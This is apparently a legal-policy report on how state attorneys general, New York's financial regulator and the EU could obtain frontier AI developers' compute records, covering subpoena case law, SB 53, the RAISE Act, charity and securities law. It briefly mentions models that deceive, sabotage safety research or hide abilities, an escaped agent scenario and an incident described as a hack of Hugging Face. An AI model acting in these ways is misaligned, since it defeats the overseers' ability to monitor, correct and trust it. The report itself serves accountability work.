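The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961). The attorney general was investigating whether concrete block makers had broken competition law, and subpoenaed about 15 months of documents from the manufacturer Rocklite Products. Rocklite didn't produce them, and a lower court held the company and four of its officers in contempt.

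The court rejected Rocklite's argument that the attorney general couldn't use the general power because the competition statutes had their own rules for gathering evidence. It held that those rules applied once a lawsuit had begun, and that the general power covered the investigation before it. This helps the attorney general under SB 53, which has no rules of its own for gathering evidence, so a developer would have even less basis for that argument than Rocklite had.

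The court also held that the attorney general doesn't need to file charges first or have evidence of a violation. Borrowing from the US Supreme Court, it compared the power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Rocklite and its officers escaped punishment, however, because the papers lacked a legally required notice telling the employee who received them that he was accepting them on the company's behalf. *Government Code section 11184* now specifies how to serve a subpoena.

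Under *Brovelli*, a department that subpoenas company records must have authority to make the inquiry, its demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be "reasonably relevant".

The attorney general's investigation must concern a possible violation of a law he enforces, such as SB 53 or consumer-protection law. Curiosity about the industry or a wish to help write future legislation would not be enough.

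A request for "monthly chip-hours by project tag from 1 March to 31 August 2026" would be definite and hard to misunderstand, while one for "all records concerning compute" would invite objections.

The records have to be relevant to the suspected violation. This is an easier test than Article 91's "necessary", because the attorney general doesn't have to explain why less intrusive evidence wouldn't be enough. He still needs a specific legal question that the figures would help to answer, and finding one is the main difficulty.

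A subpoena would have several advantages over the EU's powers. The attorney general could use interrogatories to ask for a breakdown that the developer had never compiled in one document. He could require the engineer who manages the cluster to explain under oath how staff label their jobs, whereas Article 92 doesn't let the AI Office interview anyone. He could also subpoena a cloud company for its bills to the developer, which Article 91 doesn't allow. The bills wouldn't separate safety work from capability work, but they would help him check the total.

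SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts a document it must publish to keep the unredacted information for five years. If the developer blacks out a compute figure in its framework, the attorney general can subpoena the original, much as SB 1047 would have let him request it. The law doesn't require developers to keep scheduler logs, so he would have to seek those before developers deleted them.

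Under the California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 09-902* (2011), a county's district attorney can issue the same subpoenas as the attorney general when investigating a breach of the Unfair Competition Law, California's main law against dishonest business practices. The district attorney must first reasonably believe that someone has broken that law. San Francisco's district attorney could therefore investigate a misleading claim by OpenAI or Anthropic, both headquartered there, but could not sue for penalties under SB 53.

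### When a framework promises resources

The most direct basis for subpoenaing a developer's compute records would be a promise in its framework. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish these frameworks. If a developer promises resources for safety in its framework and doesn't provide them, it has broken the law, and compute records may be the best evidence.

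A developer's safety framework can make compute relevant without using the word. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which predates SB 53, called for tests in which researchers had "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". To check whether a developer had kept a promise like that, an investigator would need to find out what resources the testers had, including compute.

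The attorney general could subpoena only records relevant to what the developer had promised. Suppose the imaginary developer's framework says that evaluation teams will get all the compute they need. He could ask for records of the 15 units used on safety evaluations, the teams' requests for compute and any requests that managers refused. He would have little reason to ask about the 450 units that served customers. If the framework said that safety research would keep pace with capability research, he could also demand records of the 250 units used for capability experiments and compare how the compute for each kind of research had changed over a year.

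Many developers won't promise anything so specific in their frameworks. SB 53 doesn't list resources among the subjects a framework must cover. It does require a description of "internal governance practices to ensure implementation", but a developer can meet that requirement by naming a committee and the executive in charge.

A framework might also include commitments from other documents, because developers must describe how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices. If a company states in its Californian framework that it follows the EU's Code of Practice, the attorney general could argue that it has also adopted the Code's commitment to give risk staff enough "computational resources". The company would reply that describing its approach to a standard doesn't make the whole standard enforceable in California. That reply would be harder to defend if the company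 had written "we comply with the Code" than if it had written "the Code informs our approach".

The first public accusation under this part of SB 53 shows how much depends on the wording of a developer's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. Although the dispute wasn't about compute, a company accused of giving its testers too little compute could also argue that it had never promised what its critics thought.

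Developers can also withdraw a promise by revising their framework, which they may do at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The attorney general could still investigate the period when the old version applied. Over time, though, developers that fear subpoenas have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

### When a public claim opens the records

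When a developer makes a public claim about how much compute it uses for safety, the attorney general has a factual question to investigate. The developer's records can show whether it used 10% of its compute on safety in July, unlike the question of whether it does "enough" for safety, which is partly a matter of opinion.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The first rule covers a figure for computing power spent on safety if the developer presents it as evidence that it controls catastrophic risk. The rule might not apply if "safety" in the statement mainly meant preventing rude answers.

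The Unfair Competition Law is broader, prohibiting "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and misleading advertising. A statement can violate the law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the speaker did not intend to deceive. Violating another statute also counts as an "unlawful" practice, so a false statement that violated SB 53 could violate this law too.

A figure for safety compute might count as commercial speech even if a developer publishes it in a research post instead of an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court considered press releases and letters, including letters to university presidents and athletic directors, in which Nike defended the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that these could count as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience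 that included its customers. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were false. A claim about safety compute also describes a company's own operations, and some customers care about it, but a claim made only in testimony to legislators would be further from advertising.

Bonta has used a subpoena this way before. In 2022 he subpoenaed ExxonMobil while investigating whether the petrochemical industry had misled the public about how much plastic it could recycle. In 2024 he sued the company, partly under the laws against false advertising and unfair competition.

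To see what a subpoena might produce, suppose the imaginary developer announces that "10% of our compute goes to safety". The claim is accurate under the broadest definition of safety work, but alignment research alone takes only 1.5%. The attorney general could demand:

- the calculation, including its definitions and the period it covers
- the records of compute from which staff took the numbers
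- drafts and messages in which staff discussed which figure to publish
- the same figures for the months before and after

The drafts may be the most revealing. An email that reads "use the broad definition, 1.5% looks terrible" would suggest that managers knew readers would misunderstand the claim. Figures for other months would show whether the company had chosen an unusually good month to report.

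If a developer has published a percentage, the total it was calculated from is also relevant, and the developer can hardly object to a question about it. The AI Office would find that total harder to demand than the safety figure. The developer could still argue that the attorney general needs only the total of 1,000 units, not how the other 900 were split. If it had published safety's share of research and development, as Anthropic did for a week in July 2026, the attorney general would also need to know where research ended and customer service began.

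SB 53 exempts statements that developers make in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic, for example, could say it based its 6% figure on best-effort labels, and no public evidence suggests the figure is wrong. The exemption would help the company avoid a penalty, but it would be a poor reason to refuse a subpoena, because investigators can't judge good faith without seeing how the company arrived at the number.

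OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its existing compute to alignment would be harder to pursue. OpenAI made the pledge before SB 53 existed, so only consumer-protection law could apply. A broken promise isn't automatically a false statement, so investigators would look for evidence that OpenAI never intended to keep the pledge or later falsely said it was keeping it.

OpenAI could also say that the four-year pledge runs until July 2027. The attorney general's deadline to sue may fall at about the same time, because the Unfair Competition Law normally allows four years. In early 2027, the attorney general could use a subpoena to ask for the amount of compute the 20% was based on, the amount OpenAI had since given to alignment and any decision to change the plan.

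This approach is unfair to developers that publish figures, because publishing exposes them to more questions. Anthropic, for example, has given the attorney general more to ask about than most of its rivals have. A company that writes only "safety is central to everything we do" has made no claim that a scheduler log could disprove. The attorney general could reduce the unfairness by sending similar questions to every large developer, since *Brovelli* doesn't require suspicion. But if a company has made no checkable claim, he would have to find another legal question to which its answers were relevant.

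### OpenAI's charitable duties

The attorney general has additional authority over OpenAI alone, because he supervises charities. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received about 26% of its shares.

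California law lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes. Under section 12588 of the Government Code, he can order the charity, or any other person or company, to testify and produce records. He doesn't need to suspect fraud. The OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware corporation, but the law also covers charities from other states that operate in California. His office wrote to OpenAI in December 2024 to ask for details of the planned restructuring.

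OpenAI could first reasonably object that a power to check how a charity uses its property doesn't obviously extend to every chip rented by a business the charity controls. The company buys the compute with money from investors, lenders and customers, while the Foundation's assets are its shares, its cash and its right to choose the company's directors.

The restructuring terms help the attorney general answer this. Bonta agreed not to oppose the reorganisation after OpenAI made commitments about safety, and Delaware's attorney general secured similar ones. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety and security committee oversees the company's practices and can require safeguards or stop the release of a model. The committee's chair doesn't sit on the company's board but may attend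 its meetings.

These terms make safety oversight one of the Foundation's main jobs, though none of them sets an amount of compute for safety. The attorney general can ask whether the Foundation is able to do that job. A committee that can stop a release needs to know whether the people testing the model had enough compute to find its dangers. If managers had cut the testers' compute by half without telling the committee, the attorney general would have reason to doubt that the Foundation was in control.

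The attorney general's best demand would start with the committee's own papers. He could ask what information it had received about compute for evaluations and alignment research since October 2025, what it had asked for and whether the company had refused. Those records belong to the charity, so OpenAI's first objection wouldn't apply to them. If they showed that the committee had never seen how the company splits its compute, he could ask the company for that information and explain why the committee needed it. The company could much more easily resist a demand for every scheduler log if he sent it before looking at the committee's papers.

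The rule that directors consider only the mission might support a broader question. Choosing whether to give computing power to safety research or a new product is partly a commercial decision, but if the board discussed it as a safety issue, the directors should have set profit aside. Minutes of that discussion would show how they decided and might include the allocation.

This route also gives the attorney general more time, because California generally allows him ten years to sue over a charity's assets. He could therefore investigate the 2023 pledge well after the consumer-protection deadline. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI when OpenAI made the pledge, so he could ask whether breaking it was consistent with the charity's purpose. This route doesn't apply to Anthropic, Google or Meta, because no charity controls them.

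### Enforcement by December 2026

As of early December 2026, Bonta was not known to have sued any developer under SB 53 or to have subpoenaed compute records. Mission Local reported in September that he had announced an investigation into OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, but the report doesn't identify the law he was relying on.

That investigation could lead to questions about compute even though the emergency office had decided that the hack wasn't reportable, because SB 53's rules on frameworks and false statements apply whether or not an event counts as a critical safety incident. If OpenAI's framework promised to monitor internal agents, Bonta could ask how many of their actions the monitor had checked, how much compute it had used and whether engineers had asked for more. He would have less reason to ask about OpenAI's customer traffic or its next training run.

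Legislators have also struggled to find out whether the law is working. At the August hearing on the hack, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her committee's version of the bill a year earlier would have required every large developer to send the attorney general a summary of an independent audit, starting in 2030.

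The law may soon change. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Until legislators strengthen the law, a request for compute records in California must rest on what a developer has promised or claimed or, in OpenAI's case, on the charity that controls it.

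## What can New York's attorney general and financial regulator obtain?

In California, a demand for compute records has to be based on something a developer has promised or claimed. New York may soon have another basis. Its AI statute, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services add reporting duties by rule, without new legislation. The office could probably require figures on the compute a developer uses to run its models internally and to check them for danger. A rule covering how a developer divides all its compute would be harder to defend.

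The state's attorney general, Letitia James, also has subpoena powers much older than the Act. The broadest is in the Martin Act, New York's 1921 securities-fraud statute. It covers what Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, tells investors.

### Two versions of the RAISE Act

Many accounts of the RAISE Act describe a version that has since been replaced. Legislators passed that version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing changes with them. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed Senate Bill 8828, which repealed the first version and replaced it with a text much closer to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate (2026)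 has the final wording on its website.

| Subject | First version (2025) | Final Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Over $100 million spent on compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety document | Attorney general and homeland security division can see it unredacted | Developer publishes it and keeps any redacted parts for five years |
| Records of safety tests | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No equivalent |
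| Incident reports | Go to the attorney general and homeland security division | Go to the new office |

The first version of the RAISE Act would have given the attorney general access to more material. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* told developers to expect regulators to see unredacted material on request. If a developer had blacked out the compute budget for its tests, the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted page, whereas under the final Act she needs a subpoena.

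The other two losses also concern compute. A record detailed enough for an outsider to repeat a test would normally show how many attempts the developer made and how long each could run. The law also lost a threshold of $100 million in compute spending, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still listed that December. Officials would have needed spending figures to decide whom the law covered, but now they need only a company's revenue and the size of its largest training run.

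### What the new office receives

The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 10 November the office opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January.

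Developers will send DIGIT three kinds of document:

- reports of critical safety incidents
- disclosure statements, which work as a registration
- summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use

New York's incident reports must contain the same four things as California's, so a developer can complete one without mentioning compute. But the developer must file within 72 hours of determining that an incident has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has, compared with 15 days in California. If an agent escapes, the shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of requesting the scheduler logs before the developer deletes them.

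The disclosure statement names the company, its offices, its main owners and three people to contact. The contacts are responsible for "receiving inquiries" from DIGIT and other government bodies, but the Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to answer them.

As in California, the weakness of the summaries of internal use is that the developer decides what to assess and how much of it to summarise. But DIGIT has more bargaining power, because a developer in New York must report every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule, while a Californian developer may choose any reasonable one. A company that would prefer to report twice a year might accept a condition in return, such as including the compute it uses to monitor its internal agents. DIGIT couldn't impose that condition on a company willing to report quarterly.

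James may see these documents too, because the Act requires DIGIT to consider passing incident reports and summaries to her office. Her investigators could then test factual claims in them, such as "a second model checks every action our agents take." DIGIT may also send the documents to other government bodies. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that other states could receive them through a platform that financial regulators already use.

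The Act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A released chatbot clearly qualifies. A research model that a developer runs only for its staff in San Francisco may not qualify, but it would once researchers in a New York office started using it.

DIGIT should at least be able to afford staff, because large developers pay its costs "in pro rata shares". The Act doesn't say what the shares are proportional to. If DIGIT based them on compute, it would need to know each developer's total compute, but not how the developer divides it.

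### Could a rule require the compute split?

New York's final RAISE Act grants much broader rulemaking authority than California's SB 53, which lets the state's emergency office make rules only about which federal reporting standards developers may follow. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists this authority among the Act's main features.

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". DIGIT also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that doing so would serve safety and transparency in line with the Act's purpose. The section lists three examples after the words "including but not limited to": information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office.

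The second sentence supports a compute rule fairly well, because its examples are expressly not a complete list and the only test is whether the information would serve safety and transparency. The Act's opening findings also help. They state that developers do not all provide "consistent and sufficient" information, and they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". Safety shares are inconsistent in this way. The imaginary developer that uses 1,000 units of compute a month could report anything from 1.5% to 16.7%, depending on how it defines safety work. A rule that fixed the definitions would let officials compare companies.

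The statement that DIGIT "may consider" new requirements can be read as letting it impose them, though a developer would first argue that it permits only consideration. An agency needs no permission to consider a rule, so the developer's reading would leave the sentence without effect, and courts avoid interpretations that do that to part of a statute. The sentence also appears in a section headed "Rulemaking authority".

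The developer's next argument is stronger. When a statute lists examples, courts often limit its general words to things of the same kind. All three examples here concern safety documents or incidents, while a breakdown of compute is a record of how a company runs its business. DIGIT could reply that a table of compute for safety tests is closer to a safety protocol than to a sales ledger. That reply works for the 15 units used for safety evaluations, but it is weak for the 450 units that serve customers.

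New York's courts also stop agencies from settling policy questions that belong to legislators. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, struck down a public health council's restrictions on indoor smoking. The council had a very broad mandate to protect health, but legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on smoking, and the court held that the council had made the choice for them. The same court has given the Department of Financial Services more latitude in its own field. In 2022 it upheld a rule requiring insurance agents to act in the customer's best interest when recommending life insurance and annuities.

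A compute rule would fall between those cases. It would require a developer to report its choices but not change them, so it would intrude less than a smoking ban. But the department has supervised insurance for much longer than AI, and a judge might defer less to its view of which chip-hours matter.

A pending bill gives developers another argument. In late October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced what supporters call RAISE Act 2.0, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, and would require them to:

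- report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated
- report a significant increase in risk or in automated research within 72 hours
- admit independent examiners with a state licence

DIGIT could also limit the compute a developer uses for training and automated research. Developers would argue that the Act's Senate sponsor would not be proposing a law to require such reports if the present Act already allowed DIGIT to require them. This argument has limited force, because legislators often write a duty into law to make it certain or permanent. But if the Legislature voted down the bill and DIGIT then adopted the bill's reporting provisions by rule, that rule would look much more like the one in *Boreali*.

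DIGIT would therefore be wise to tie a rule to a duty already in the Act. The rule could require summaries of internal use to include the chip-hours the developer used to run frontier models internally, to monitor them, and to test them for catastrophic risk. For the imaginary developer, the first figure would include 150 of the 250 units for capability experiments, because those 150 units run its released model as a research assistant. DIGIT could issue this rule under the first sentence of section 1429, because it would implement the reporting duty instead of adding a new one. Officials still wouldn't learn about the other 100 units of capability experiments or the 200 units of final training runs, so they couldn't calculate a safety share.

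A rule requiring developers to report all seven lines of their compute would depend on the second sentence. DIGIT would have to explain why capability compute bears on safety. Its best argument, which the AI Office could also make, is that faster capability research brings new risks sooner. A court could accept this. The rule would be easier to defend if it left out the figure for customers or let developers report a single total for everything else.

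#### Adding compute to the registration form

DIGIT might try to avoid the dispute by adding compute to the registration form. Section 1428 is broadly worded, requiring the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office", but the items it then lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts. The developer must also file again whenever the information materially changes. If managers revised the compute split every month, the developer would be filing almost constantly, which suggests that legislators had more stable facts in mind, such as ownership.

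Adding a line to a form could also require a rule. New York's administrative procedure law exempts forms from rulemaking only if they explain existing duties and have no legal effect of their own. To make a rule, the department has to publish a proposal and normally allow at least 60 days for comments. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that DIGIT had proposed any rule under section 1429.

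### Can the department examine a developer like a bank?

The Department of Financial Services can examine the records of the banks and insurers it supervises without suspecting wrongdoing. If its examiners could do the same at an AI developer, DIGIT would have little need for a compute rule.

Alston & Bird, another law firm, correctly says that the department now has direct authority over large AI developers, including those outside financial services. But that authority comes from the RAISE Act, which has no provision on examinations. The department's examination powers come from the Banking Law and the Insurance Law, and apply to companies that hold, or should hold, a licence or similar approval under those laws. The RAISE Act is part of a different statute, the General Business Law, and filing a disclosure statement does not make a developer subject to those examination powers.

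The superintendent who heads the department can also issue subpoenas when investigating financial fraud or misconduct under other laws the superintendent enforces. The RAISE Act might be one of those laws, because it lets DIGIT penalise a developer for false information in its disclosure statement. If so, the department could defend a subpoena to check a statement. At present, that subpoena would produce ownership records, because the statement doesn't have to mention compute. If a rule required developers to include compute, the department would receive their figures and could argue that it may also subpoena the logs behind them.

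The department can ask banks and insurers about the AI they buy. In September 2026 it told them that the launch of a powerful new model could be a reason to update their assessments of cyber risk (Law360, *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*). In December it began asking about AI agents that deal with consumers of financial services, including agents from AI developers (Insurance Journal, *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used*, 2026). A bank might know how its supplier tests a model, but it is unlikely to know how many chips the supplier gives to alignment research.

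### The attorney general's subpoenas

On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the RAISE Act. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will also give technical help to investigators elsewhere in her office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). That help would be useful in inquiries about compute, because someone has to understand a scheduler log before drafting a demand for it.

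From January, New York's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer on much the same grounds as California's can, including breaches of the developer's own framework. The two states' frameworks cover the same subjects, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* nonetheless calls the frameworks identical. Because of the difference in wording, a framework that says only that a committee oversees testing is easier to challenge in New York, and a more detailed one gives investigators more promises to check.

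Like SB 53, the RAISE Act includes no power to gather evidence before suing. Three older statutes supply it.

| Statute | What it covers | A compute question it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Law, section 63(12) | Repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business | Did the testers get the resources the framework promised? |
| General Business Law, section 349 | Deceptive, unfair or abusive business practices | Did a published safety share mislead customers? |
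| Martin Act | Fraud in selling securities | Do internal figures match what investors read? |

*Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988) sets the test for a valid subpoena. The attorney general was investigating whether brewers had broken competition law by giving their distributors exclusive territories, and the brewers asked the courts to cancel his subpoenas. The Court of Appeals held that the records need only be reasonably related to a proper subject of investigation. A company that objects must show that the records are "utterly irrelevant to any proper inquiry", or that the subpoena obviously can't uncover anything legitimate.

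New York courts also expect an attorney general to have some factual basis for starting an inquiry, though it can be slight. An employee's complaint would be enough, as would two published figures that conflict. California's attorney general doesn't need a factual basis, because *Brovelli* allows an inquiry simply to confirm that a company is obeying the law.

#### Repeated illegality

Section 63(12) works well alongside the RAISE Act because it covers any illegal business conduct. If a developer promises in its framework to give evaluation teams the compute they request, each cut to those requests breaches the framework and so the Act. If a former employee reported that managers had cut the requests for three models in a row, James could subpoena the same records as her Californian counterpart.

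The RAISE Act doesn't confine James to its own enforcement section, though the developer might argue that it does. The Act preserves "rights or remedies under existing law", and a power to investigate illegality is an obvious example. She couldn't use the Act against cuts that managers made before 1 January 2027.

The statute defines "repeated" to include a single course of conduct that affects more than one person, so one misleading claim to many customers can qualify. Its definition of fraud also includes a "false promise". The attorney general normally has six years to sue, which for OpenAI's 2023 pledge of compute for alignment would give James until about July 2029, two years longer than California's consumer-protection law is likely to allow.

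#### Deceptive and unfair practices

Section 349 supports the same kind of inquiry into a public claim as California's consumer law, and a recent amendment broadened it. Courts used to require that the conduct be aimed at consumers or affect the public at large. Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) explains that the FAIR Business Practices Act removed that requirement for the attorney general, who can now protect businesses and nonprofits too. The attorney general could therefore investigate what a developer told a hospital or a software company about its safety work, even if the developer never advertised the claim to the public.

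The amendment also lets her pursue "unfair" practices, broadly those that cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits. A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing about it. Federal regulators have used the same idea against companies whose weak computer security exposed customers' data. If a model injured New Yorkers after its developer had cut back on testing, James could ask how much compute went to testing and who decided to cut it.

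This would be a new use of the law, and it would require an actual or likely injury. The demand would also have to relate closely to the cause of that injury. After a misuse filter failed, for example, James could ask about the 10 units that run the filters and about any proposal to screen more traffic, but she would struggle to explain why she needed the budget for the next training run.

There was no sign by early December 2026 that James had used any of the three statutes to demand a developer's compute records.

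### What Anthropic told its investors

The Martin Act covers fraud in selling or promoting securities in New York, and it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. Federal law limits states' control over offerings of nationally listed shares but still lets states investigate fraud, so James can investigate Anthropic despite its federal registration.

The statute allows James to investigate when fraud appears to her "upon complaint or otherwise", or when she believes an investigation is in the public interest. She can subpoena documents and witnesses and, more unusually, require a company to file a written statement of the facts on a form she designs. She could in principle send Anthropic a form with seven blank lines for compute and require it to fill them in, even if the company had never put those numbers in one document.

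The attorney general would still have to connect the form to securities. She could test one sentence in the registration statement, where Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses compute as a total and not by workload. Anthropic's July estimate of the safety share doesn't contradict this, because a company can estimate a split once for a research post and still plan its purchases from the total. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic did otherwise.

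The picture would change if an employee told James that executives received a breakdown by workload every Monday and used it to decide how many chips to lease. She would then have a specific statement, a reason to doubt it and records that could settle the matter. Her demand could cover:

- the breakdowns that executives received in the year before the share sale
- the papers they used when they approved large purchases of compute
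- drafts of the sentence in the registration statement, with comments from finance staff
- any breakdown the company gave to the banks that sold the shares

The Monday reports would contain most of the split. The attorney general could also subpoena the banks for their copies, since the Martin Act lets her subpoena anyone with relevant records. New York courts upheld a subpoena to PwC, ExxonMobil's auditor, when an earlier attorney general was investigating ExxonMobil.

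Without a complaint of this kind, the attorney general would have to rely on the public-interest ground. A court might uphold a broad demand on that ground alone under *Anheuser-Busch*, but the judge would want to know which statement to investors the compute records could prove false.

#### What matters to an investor

A misstatement counts under the Martin Act only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Investors care a great deal about how much compute serves paying customers, because that compute brings in revenue now, while the return on research depends on future products. This favours different figures from those easiest to get in Europe, where the AI Office can justify asking about safety tests much more easily than about customer traffic. Gan could already use Anthropic's accounts to work out an upper limit on compute for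 paying customers, and an inquiry could obtain the actual figure. At the imaginary developer, an inquiry would separate the 460 units for customers and misuse filters from the 540 for research and development.

The safety share within those 540 units is harder to obtain. An investor might not care whether alignment research took 15 units or 30. The figure would become material if the company had presented its safety work as a reason to invest, or had warned that a safety failure could ruin the business while hiding a cut in the work meant to prevent one. James could also argue that Anthropic's 6% estimate for July influenced investors, since the company published it shortly before selling shares. Anthropic would answer that it wrote the post to inform the public rather than to sell stock.

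James can also use the Martin Act to ask about planned compute, which Article 91 of the EU AI Act barely covers. The Martin Act prohibits promises to investors that go "beyond reasonable expectation" or that existing circumstances don't justify. If a developer told investors that it would double its safety compute in 2027, James could ask for the 2027 budget.

The ExxonMobil investigation shows that New York's attorney general can use the act to obtain extensive internal records and still fail to prove a case. The attorney general subpoenaed the company in 2015 over its statements about climate change, and eventually focused on whether the costs of future carbon rules that the company used in internal planning matched those it described to investors. The state obtained a very large number of internal documents and sued in 2018, but lost at trial in 2019, when the judge found that it had not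 proved that ExxonMobil misled reasonable investors. A compute inquiry would also compare a company's internal numbers with its public ones.

James could not use a Martin Act inquiry to decide whether Anthropic spends enough on safety. A company that truthfully told investors "we give 1% of our compute to safety" would not have misled them, even if the figure was alarming. She also could not easily justify demanding the names or results of research projects, because the finance department's totals would be enough to test most statements about costs.

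The act also covers other developers, because it applies to private sales of securities as well as public ones. But Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and compute for AI safety is a tiny part of their costs. James would find it much harder to argue that their investors bought or sold shares because of that compute.

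## What happens if a developer refuses, goes to court or gives wrong figures?

A developer that refuses to disclose its compute split faces the largest penalties in the EU, where the Commission can fine it a share of its worldwide turnover. The California and New York AI statutes set much smaller penalties, but a company that ignores a state subpoena will eventually have to appear before a judge, who can hold its executives in contempt.

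Wrong figures are harder to deal with. Officials can check a developer's total compute against several outside records, but few of those would show that the developer had labelled capability research as safety research.

### What a refusal costs

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider fails to comply with an Article 91 request or withholds access for an Article 92 evaluation, without proving that the provider broke any safety duty. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all the failures it lists, although Christoph gives a lower one for these two, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

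California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). Legislators cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly, and AI Law Wiki lists New York's original amounts as $10 million and $30 million.

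Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is about $128,000 a minute.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
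| EU AI Act, 3% of four such quarters | About $2 billion | 11 days |

The EU figure is a projection. A fine imposed in 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of that year was $1.4 billion. Four quarters at that level would lower the maximum to about $170 million. The Commission must also keep any fine proportionate and consider how serious the failure was, how long it lasted, and any commitments made under the Code of Practice. A first refusal to provide one table would be unlikely to result in the maximum fine.

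In the two states, the maximum penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations. If a developer repeated the same false claim in four quarterly summaries and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York.

A developer that publishes a misleading safety share could pay far more under California's consumer law than under SB 53, where the penalty might be only $1 million. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count every misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total could be large if the material reached many customers. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

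### Can a company ignore a "simple" request?

The AI Office called its August 2026 letters "simple" requests. Competition law lets companies ignore such requests without a fine, but Article 101 of the AI Act makes no exception for them. Stan (2026) likewise reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request.

A company that ignored one of these letters would still have a defence. Under Article 91, a request must state the fines for wrong answers but need not mention fines for failing to reply. By contrast, under the European Commission's text of Article 92, a request for access must state the fines for failing to provide it. The company could argue that the Commission's use of a familiar term, without a warning about failing to reply, led it to believe that answering was optional.

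I think the Commission could lawfully fine a company for ignoring a simple request, but it would be unwise to try without sending a second request that is clearly compulsory. Henning reports that the Commission would send a further request first, which suggests that officials agree.

### Fines and court orders

A fine punishes a refusal but doesn't produce the records, so in competition cases the Commission also uses penalties for each day of delay. It threatened Facebook with €8 million a day in a dispute over search terms, which became the case *Meta Platforms Ireland*.

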